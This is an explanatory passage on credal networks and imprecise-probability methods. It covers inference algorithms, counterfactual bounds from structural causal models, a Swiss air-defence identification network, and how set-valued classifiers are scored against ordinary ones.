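Enrico Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published the 2U algorithm in 1998. It computes exact bounds under strong independence, but only if the graph is a polytree and every variable is binary. De Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that updating polytrees is NP-hard when variables can have any number of values. Mauá and colleagues later showed that the problem is NP-hard even in trees whose variables have at most three values.

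These results concern exact answers in the worst case. In 2012 Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon showed that an algorithm can approximate the bounds to any chosen accuracy, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of the allowed error. Their result assumes strong independence. It also assumes fixed limits on the number of values per variable and on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

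Under epistemic irrelevance, the tree algorithm of de Cooman and colleagues is exact for variables with any finite number of values, and its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes. It can sometimes be used under strong independence too. For hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states produces one observation per state, Mauá and colleagues proved that both notions give the same bounds on the latest state given the observations, so the algorithm computes them under either notion.

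### Algorithms in practice

According to Cozman and Mauá, exact optimisation on general graphs handles a few dozen variables at most. Larger networks need approximations, such as GL2U, which Antonucci developed in a 2008 doctoral thesis. GL2U rewrites every variable as a group of binary variables and then applies a version of 2U that can run on graphs with loops. In the thesis's tests, a competing local search ran out of memory on networks with more than 80 nodes, but GL2U did not.

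Cozman and Mauá rate a later method from the group, ApproxLP, as the best approximate algorithm. It fixes the distributions of all variables except one, solves the resulting linear program, and moves on to the next variable. In the disease example, suppose the search for the upper value of P(a | b) starts at the lower value, 0.37. Raising P(a) to 0.4 gives 0.61, then raising P(b | a) to 0.9 gives 0.67, and then lowering P(b | not a) to 0.1 gives the correct 0.86. In a larger network, the search can stop before it reaches the correct value if only changing several variables together would improve the result. ApproxLP's intervals can therefore be too narrow but never too wide.

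CREMA, the group's open-source library for credal networks, includes ApproxLP and an exact method that works with the vertices of the credal sets.

Some applications need approximations that err in the other direction, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) study this for chains of variables in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*. Belief functions assign probability to sets of values as well as to single values. In the disease example, 0.2 goes to "disease", 0.6 to "no disease" and the remaining 0.2 to "either". For the "either" part, the method multiplies the two lower probabilities of a positive test, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, where the exact calculation would use the smaller one, 0.1. The resulting interval for P(b) is [0.214, 0.546], which contains the exact interval, [0.22, 0.54].

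The loss is small here, but Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful outside specific settings. Exact inference is already tractable on the chains they tested, so tests on harder graphs are needed to show whether the method is useful.

### Causal questions as credal networks

Since 2020 the group has used credal networks to answer causal questions that data alone cannot settle. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. The trial does not determine what share of patients recover only because of the drug, since nobody observes the same patient both with and without it.

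Every patient belongs to one of four response types. Let A be the percentage who recover either way. The 70% who recover with the drug either belong to this group or are helped by the drug, so 70 − A percent are helped. The 40% who recover without it either belong to this group or are harmed by the drug, so 40 − A percent are harmed. The remaining A − 10 percent never recover. No percentage can be negative, so A lies between 10 and 40, and the drug helps between 30% and 60% of patients.

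| Response type | Recovers with drug | Recovers without | Share if A = 40 | Share if A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes | 40% | 10% |
| Helped | Yes | No | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed | No | Yes | 0% | 30% |
| Never | No | No | 30% | 0% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in both extreme cases, but it harms nobody in one and 30% of patients in the other. Among treated patients who recovered, the share who owe their recovery to the drug is between 43% (30/70) and 86% (60/70). Unlike the intervals from Walley's model, these counterfactual bounds do not shrink to a point as data accumulate, so even after a trial with a million patients, the share of patients the drug helps could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

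In a structural causal model, each observed variable is a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background variable. Here the background variable is the response type. Type and treatment together determine recovery, so the function is known, but the distribution of types is unknown. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020), in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, proved that the observed data impose linear constraints on the distributions of background variables. The distributions that satisfy these constraints form a credal set, which here is the line between the last two columns of the table. All the other tables in the network contain only zeros and ones.

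To answer a "what would have happened" question, the method duplicates the observed variables, with both copies sharing the background variables. It sets the drug to "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Ordinary credal-network algorithms then compute bounds on the probability of recovery in the first copy but not in the second. If the data determine the answer, the bounds coincide.

The translation is compact when each observed variable depends on at most one background variable, but it does not make the problem easy. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) prove in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* that even computing the effect of an intervention is NP-hard on polytrees. The number of response types also grows rapidly with the number of causes. A yes/no variable has 4 types with one yes/no cause, 16 with two and 65,536 with four.

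Newer work builds on this translation. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) describes a separate credal set for each background variable and bounds a query by evaluating it across the compatible models.

### Bounds from repeated expectation-maximisation

For larger models, the group turned to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for estimating distributions with unobserved variables. *Causal Expectation-Maximisation* (2020) introduced the method, and the 2023 paper extends and tests it. It works as follows:

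1. Choose a random starting distribution for each background variable.
2. For every record in the data, compute how probable each background value is, given that record and the current distribution.
3. Average these probabilities over all records to get a new distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit to the data stops improving. Discard the result if the fit is worse than the best possible one, which follows directly from the observed frequencies.
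5. Compute the answer to the causal question in the resulting model, which is a single number.
6. Start again from another random distribution. After many runs, report the smallest and largest answers.

In the drug trial, suppose half of the patients got the drug and the first run starts with 25% of patients in each type. A treated patient who recovered must be "always" or "helped", and the current distribution makes these equally likely, so each type gets half of the record. After one round, the share of "helped" patients rises from 25% to 32.5%. It settles at about 41%, where the model reproduces both recovery rates. A run with a different starting distribution would settle at another value between 30% and 60%.

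Each accepted run therefore gives one point inside the exact interval, and the reported range is too narrow unless the runs include both endpoints. Zaffalon and colleagues estimate the remaining gap by assuming that the answers follow a beta distribution over the exact interval. Their formula also covers the case where every run gives the same answer. After nine identical answers, the probability that the data determine the answer is about 98.5%, and after ten it exceeds 99%.

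They tested the method on 101 artificial models with 5 to 19 variables. With fewer than 200 runs, the error relative to the interval's width was below 0.1 in most cases. For the drug trial, an error of 0.1 would mean reporting an interval of roughly 33% to 57%. Exact bounds were available only for small models. For the others, they compared the results with those of the same EM method using more than 300 runs and a correction for the estimated gap, so the test could miss errors common to both. ApproxLP was slightly more accurate where it applied.

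On the Asia network for lung disease, 71 runs matched the exact bounds to two decimals for four of the five possible causes of breathlessness. For smoking, the method found [0.24, 0.51] instead of the exact [0.23, 0.53].

A larger case concerned cancer patients who would prefer to die at home but often die in hospital. Zaffalon and colleagues had no access to the patients' records, so they generated data from an earlier model. The estimated share of patients who would die at home with home assistance but in hospital without it was [0.30, 0.31]. The corresponding shares were [0.03, 0.10] for the patient's awareness of dying and [0.06, 0.10] for the family's. The gap is wide enough that the ranking would probably hold even if these ranges are somewhat too narrow. Zaffalon and colleagues also infer that offering home assistance to everyone would cut the number of people in hospital by 30%. This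 inference is too strong, because some patients already have the service and others might respond in the opposite way.

The software for this work is CREDICI, a Java library that uses CREMA for its credal-network computations.

### What the bounds take for granted

Counterfactual bounds are computed as if the observed frequencies were exact, and Zaffalon and colleagues warn that this can fail. In their example of 700 patients, standard formulas imply that a treatment helps at most 1.5%. They then construct a model that allows only a few response types and could have produced the same data. In this model, the treatment helps 15%.

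The warning is right in principle, since a sample can differ from the population it came from. But the example is much less realistic than they suggest when they describe such data as not at all unlikely. Their model gives treated women a 47% chance of recovery, so a sample like the one in the data, where only 1 of 110 treated women recovered, would practically never occur.

### An independent comparison

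*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared the EM method with several others. Each setting had 2,000 simulated models, each with 500 observations and an unobserved variable that influenced both treatment and outcome. The EM method used 30 runs of at most 100 iterations, following examples from the group. The table compares the EM method with autobound, which computes exact bounds by polynomial optimisation. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Widths are percentages of the possible range, averaged over the intervals that contained the true value.

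| Quantity, in models with binary variables | EM: width | EM: true value missed | Autobound: width | Autobound: true value missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, no instrument | 33.1 | 4.05% | 50.0 | 0.05% |
| Share helped, no instrument | 48.2 | 0.80% | 51.6 | 0% |
| Average effect, with instrument | 28.5 | 5.70% | 40.1 | 0.99% |
| Share helped, with instrument | 42.0 | 0.60% | 43.7 | 1.72% |

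Maringgele calls the EM method the top performer in these settings because its intervals were the tightest and its misses were small, averaging about 1% of the range or less. But without an instrument, the exact bounds on the average effect always span half of the possible range, so an interval that spans only a third leaves out values that fit the data equally well. When Maringgele drew 2,000 new samples from one fixed model, the EM bounds on the average effect averaged −0.10 and 0.49, and the exact bounds averaged −0.34 and 0.66. The true value usually fell inside the shorter EM interval, probably because randomly generated models rarely have effects near the ends of the exact interval.

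More runs would widen the intervals, but the EM method was already the slowest. It averaged 4,473 seconds, compared with 85 for autobound, even though it was the only method that used several processor cores. For problems this small, an exact method is faster and safer. EM is more useful for models like the one of cancer patients, where a single variable with 65,536 response types ruled out the credal-network algorithms. For that model, 160 EM runs took about 75 minutes.

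## What a set-valued answer is worth in practice

Two years after presenting the naive credal classifier, the group applied it to medicine. In *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening*, Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2001) combined it with the Cognitive Drug Research system, a set of computerised cognitive tests widely used in dementia research. Early diagnosis matters because doctors can sometimes contain the disease while the impairment is still mild. The classifier had to learn from a database with many missing test results.

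The journal version, *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003), reports up to 95% correct predictions and good results in telling Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies, a distinction then at the frontier of dementia research. The 95% is the best result, not an average. Accuracy also means little for a credal classifier without its determinacy, because a classifier that gives a single diagnosis only for easy patients will be right about most of them.

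### Identifying aircraft in a no-fly zone

The group's best-documented credal network concerns air defence. Switzerland sets up no-fly zones around sites such as dams, nuclear power plants and the World Economic Forum in Davos. When a civil aircraft enters one without permission, the military has to judge the pilot's intention before deciding whether to fire. *Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) describes a network built for this judgement with experts from the Swiss Air Force. A journal article followed in 2009.

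The network distinguishes four kinds of intruder: a "renegade" who wants to use the aircraft as a weapon, a provocateur, a pilot who has strayed in by mistake, and a damaged aircraft. It links them to nine features, including height, speed, type of aircraft and reaction to radio calls. Radars, cameras, ground observers and interceptor pilots report on these features. For most sensors, the network has variables for how well they cover the area and how reliable they are in the current conditions.

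Past intrusions were too rare to provide frequencies, so the experts gave probability intervals. They also decided which variables influence which, and ruled out impossible combinations, such as a balloon that stays at high altitude. For the sensors, they chose levels such as "medium" and said whether they were sure of each. A fixed scheme turned each answer into a credal set, so the experts did not have to estimate dozens of probabilities, such as how likely ground observers are to recognise a low-flying aircraft under dense cloud.

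Intervals also change the result when sensors disagree. Suppose that an aircraft is equally likely to be a helicopter or not, and that two sensors each err with a probability between 0 and 0.1. If both report a helicopter, the probability that it is one lies between 0.988 and 1. If only one does, the interval is [0, 1]. A Bayesian network with an error rate of exactly 0.1 would give 1/2, the same as before the sensors reported. Antonucci and colleagues regard the wide interval as the better description of conflicting evidence. But it is this wide only because the error rates can be 0. With error rates between 0.05 and 0.1, the interval would be about [0.32, 0.68].

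The researchers tested the network on a simulated provocateur flying a helicopter very low without emitting an identification code. All four kinds of intruder started with equal probability. The network gave "renegade" an upper probability of zero and excluded "mistake", but left both "provocateur" and "damaged" as possible answers. When the researchers made the height sensors more reliable, only the correct answer remained. The computation took a few seconds.

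The results agreed with the experts' judgement, but the researchers had developed the model with those same experts, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model would work on a real intruder. The zero for "renegade" is also a strong conclusion to draw from expert opinion and an approximate algorithm, because once a probability is zero under every distribution in the set, no later observation can raise it.

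In later software, experts gave their judgements in words instead of numbers. *JavaQCredo* (Faro, Antonucci and colleagues, 2011), a program funded by the Swiss army, lets the user pick phrases such as "likely" or "less probable than" from a list. It turns each phrase into a bound on the probabilities and removes any phrase that would contradict earlier choices. If the user gives no judgement, the interval stays at [0, 1]. In *CREDO* (2013), Antonucci, Huber and colleagues added ways to combine several experts' opinions, and they tested the software on a space-security problem during a NATO multinational experiment.

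Outside the military, the group helped build a credal network that identifies where debris flows, destructive mixtures of water and sediment, are likely to start in the canton of Ticino. None of these systems is known to have gone into regular use. In a review of the field, Mauá and Cozman (2020) list them among the applications of credal networks, but conclude that many challenges in computing probabilities remain before large networks can be applied in practice.

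### How to score an answer with several classes

The central objection to credal classifiers is that they can look reliable simply by returning several classes instead of one. A classifier that always returns every class always includes the right one, but it is useless. A fair comparison with an ordinary classifier therefore needs a score that penalizes extra classes.

Discounted accuracy is the simplest such score. A prediction of k classes scores 1/k if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise, so a pair containing the true class scores 0.5. Researchers had borrowed the rule from another branch of machine learning without justifying it. In *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (2011), Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá derived it from a betting game.

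In the game, a bookmaker pays 1 for a correct class and nothing for a wrong one, and accepts bets on single classes only. A credal classifier that returns k classes has to choose one of them. If it favours some classes, it does badly when the true class is usually one of the others. If it chooses at random with equal probabilities, it wins 1/k on average when the true class is among the k, however often each class occurs. No other strategy guarantees as much, so 1/k is the value of the set to both sides.

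This derivation also shows that an ordinary classifier which always chooses a class from within the credal classifier's set will score higher if its choices are even slightly better than random. In practice, the credal classifier will almost never get the higher score in such a comparison.

There are exceptions. Mauá and other co-authors tested credal hidden Markov models on tasks such as recognising Japanese phonemes and human actions, and Mauá and Cozman report that the credal models did better than ordinary ones even on discounted accuracy. If the ordinary models' answers were among the classes the credal models returned, the ordinary models must have done worse than random guessing on the cases where the credal models were undecided.

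### Paying a bonus for caution

Zaffalon and colleagues use two doctors to illustrate what they think discounted accuracy leaves out. One always lists every possible disease. The other always names a single disease, but the records show that the choice is random. With n possible diseases, both doctors score 1/n on average, although only the first admits to knowing nothing.

They locate the difference in the variability of the scores. The first doctor earns exactly 1/n every time, and the second earns 1 occasionally and 0 otherwise. Someone who dislikes risk prefers the steady result. In economics, a concave utility function u represents this preference, because each further gain adds less than the one before. The expected utility of a score X is then approximately

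u(E[X]) + ½ u″(E[X]) Var[X],

where E[X] is the average score, Var[X] is its variance, and u″, the second derivative of u, is negative. Variance therefore lowers the value of a classifier. If a credal classifier and an ordinary one have the same average discounted accuracy, the credal one has the lower variance and anyone averse to risk should prefer it.

With two classes, the only number to choose is the utility of returning both. Zaffalon and colleagues consider values between 0.6 and 0.8 reasonable and use 0.65 in their experiments. In support, they note that a classifier that always returns both classes gets the same F1 score, a standard measure in information retrieval, as an ordinary classifier with an accuracy of about 66%.

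NCC then beats naive Bayes if this number exceeds the accuracy of naive Bayes on the cases where NCC returns both classes. They tested this on a data set of about 3,200 cases with 36 yes/no attributes, using 100 random training sets of each size. The last three columns of the table give the approximate lead of NCC over naive Bayes in percentage points, calculated from their figures on the assumption that NCC agrees with naive Bayes whenever it returns a single class.

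| Training cases | NCC returns both classes | Accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases | Lead if both classes earn 0.5 | If they earn 0.65 | If they earn 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 59% | −8.8 | +5.9 | +20.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | −13.5 | 0 | +13.5 |
| 20 | 71% | 64% | −9.9 | +0.7 | +11.4 |
| 50 | 40% | 62% | −4.8 | +1.2 | +7.2 |
| 100 | 22% | 60% | −2.2 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

Whether NCC beats naive Bayes depends on the bonus. NCC loses at every size under discounted accuracy but wins at every size with a utility of 0.8. At 0.65 its lead is mostly small, and Zaffalon and colleagues acknowledge that a utility of 0.6 would slightly favour naive Bayes. They conclude that users have to choose the value carefully.

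The largest leads are the least impressive. With five training cases, NCC returns both classes 98% of the time, so it scores almost the same as a program that always returns both. The original objection applies in full here, because the bonus rewards declining to choose between the classes.

Their experiment with artificial data is better evidence that NCC picks out the right cases. It had two classes, ten attributes and 4,000 runs for each training size. As the training set grew from 25 to 100 cases, the share of indeterminate predictions fell from 20% to 4%, and the accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases fell from 64% to 54%, which is close to guessing. But because so few predictions were still indeterminate at 100 cases, scoring each of them 0.65 gave NCC a lead of only about 0.4 of a percentage point.

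Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, extended the comparison to more classifiers, both credal and ordinary.

### Why the bonus shrinks over many predictions

The argument from risk is weaker when the total over many predictions matters more than any single one, as Zaffalon and colleagues themselves worked out. Unlike a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, a trader who makes many transactions a day cares about the total. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in that total, so a guesser's result becomes relatively steadier as the number of predictions grows.

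They compare a classifier that always returns all n classes with one that guesses at random. With the utility function log(1 + x), where x is the total score over m predictions, the first classifier's advantage is approximately

(m/n)(1 − 1/n) / [2(1 + m/n)²].

For two classes, this gives 0.056 for one prediction, 0.063 for two, 0.035 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. The advantage grows until the number of predictions equals the number of classes and then falls towards zero. An exponential utility function produces the same pattern, with a peak that depends on the degree of risk aversion.

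The bonus therefore depends on whose interests the score represents. A hospital that adds up thousands of diagnoses would have almost no reason to give the bonus on these grounds, but each of its patients would have one. The hospital might still value an indeterminate prediction because a doctor can act on it, which the betting game doesn't take into account. If a further test would correctly settle nine out of ten undecided cases and costs the equivalent of 0.1, then returning both classes is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, however many patients there are.

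### Reject options and conformal prediction

Ordinary classifiers can also avoid giving a single answer. A classifier with a reject option gives no answer when the probability of its top class is below a threshold. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and no answer 0.65, a threshold of 0.65 maximises the average score, provided the classifier's probabilities are correct. If its top-class probabilities are too high, as those of naive Bayes often are, it answers too often.

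With two classes, an indeterminate prediction looks the same as a refusal, but NCC makes it for a different reason, namely that the most probable class depends on the prior. With more than two classes, an indeterminate prediction can be informative because it may rule out most of them.

Conformal prediction also returns sets of classes, but it controls how often they contain the true one. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage and has set aside 99 cases with known classes. The method scores each case by how badly its true class fits the classifier's output. For a new case, it returns every class whose score is no higher than the 90th-lowest of those 99 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its true class's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 90%.

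This guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, but only on average over all cases. Coverage could be 95% on the easiest nine-tenths of cases and 45% on the rest. The guarantee can fail if new cases differ systematically from the ones set aside.

A credal classifier does not guarantee any particular level of coverage, and NCC2 was not designed to reach the 84% observed in the 2008 experiment. A credal classifier does guarantee that, for each class it excludes, the set it returns contains a class that is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. This guarantee is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the credal set, including the independence assumption of naive Bayes.

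The difference is clearest when data are plentiful but the classes are hard to tell apart. If one of two classes has a probability of 51% and the training set is huge, NCC returns that class alone and is wrong almost half the time. A conformal method with 90% coverage would usually return both.

### How far a model can shift before its answer changes

The robustness score that Detavernier and De Bock compute for naive Bayes has counterparts for other models. Mauá and Cozman describe one that De Bock and colleagues developed for Bayesian networks. Computing it takes about as much computation as ordinary inference, even when the decision involves several variables.

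De Campos, Mauá and colleagues extended the idea to sum-product networks, which compute probabilities through alternating layers of weighted sums and products. They replaced the weights w of each sum with the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)w + εv, where v can be any weights that add up to 1. The robustness of a prediction is the largest ε for which the predicted class remains more probable than every other class under all the weights in these sets.

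For example, a network might have a single sum over two components, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. For a new case, the first component gives class A a value of 0.5 and class B 0.2, and the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.4. The totals are 0.34 for A and 0.28 for B, so A has a probability of about 55%. The mixture that is worst for A puts all of v on the second component, which reduces A's lead to 0.06 − 0.36ε. The lead disappears at ε = 1/6, or about 0.17.

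If both components gave A 0.34 and B 0.28, the probability of A would again be 55%, but no change in the weights could alter the prediction. Robustness therefore adds information to the probability. In tests on benchmark data, de Campos, Mauá and colleagues found that robustness separated reliable from unreliable predictions more accurately than the probabilities did. A user still has to choose a robustness threshold below which to distrust a prediction, and a robust prediction can be wrong if the network's structure is wrong.

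### Credal sets in current machine learning

Like naive Bayes, a neural network outputs a single distribution, which does not show how much evidence supports it. One common remedy, the deep ensemble, trains several networks separately and averages their predictions, but the average hides disagreement among them. Three networks that give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same average as three that all give 0.6.

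In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) preserve the networks' disagreement by turning their predictions into a credal set. For every set of classes, they take the lowest probability any network gives it as its lower bound. If the only other class is "fox", the three networks above produce the interval [0.3, 0.9] for "dog". The same conversion works for Bayesian neural networks, which produce many sample predictions. The paper uses it to compare six kinds of classifier on standard image data sets.

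Their score for a prediction, where lower is better, is

distance to the truth + λ × imprecision.

The score is the distance plus λ times the imprecision, where the user chooses λ. The distance is the negative logarithm of the highest probability that the credal set gives the true class. The imprecision is zero for a single distribution and reaches log n for a set that contains every distribution over n classes. Suppose a picture shows a dog and the classifier gives "dog" a probability interval of [0.3, 0.9]. The distance is 0.11 and the imprecision is 0.42, so the score is 0.52 with λ = 1 and 0.15 with λ = 0.1. The average prediction of 0.6 scores 0.51 for both values of λ because it has no imprecision.

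Like the bonus for caution, λ determines how indecision scores relative to random guessing. With λ = 1, a classifier that returns every possible distribution gets the same score, log n, as one that gives each of the n classes a probability of 1/n. Discounted accuracy also scores total indecision and random guessing equally. Any λ below 1 favours the undecided classifier. With two classes and λ = 0.5, a completely undecided classifier scores as well as one that gives the true class a probability of 71%. A ranking of classifiers under this score should therefore be reported with its λ, just as a comparison under the Lugano measure should be reported with its utility.

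Manchingal and colleagues are at Oxford Brookes University and KU Leuven, but their paper draws on the Lugano group's work. It cites Zaffalon on credal classification, and co-author Fabio Cuzzolin published with Antonucci on credal sets in 2010. Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks developed separately from that work and usually output an averaged distribution.

*One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, presents probly, an open-source Python package that adds measures of uncertainty to existing models. Its developers used it to benchmark about 20 methods, in a paper accepted for an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2026. They group the methods by what their output can express. A set of labels, as in conformal prediction, can show that a case is ambiguous. A credal set can also show whether the ambiguity comes from the data, as with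 a blurred photograph, or from the model's limited knowledge, as with an image unlike any in the training data.
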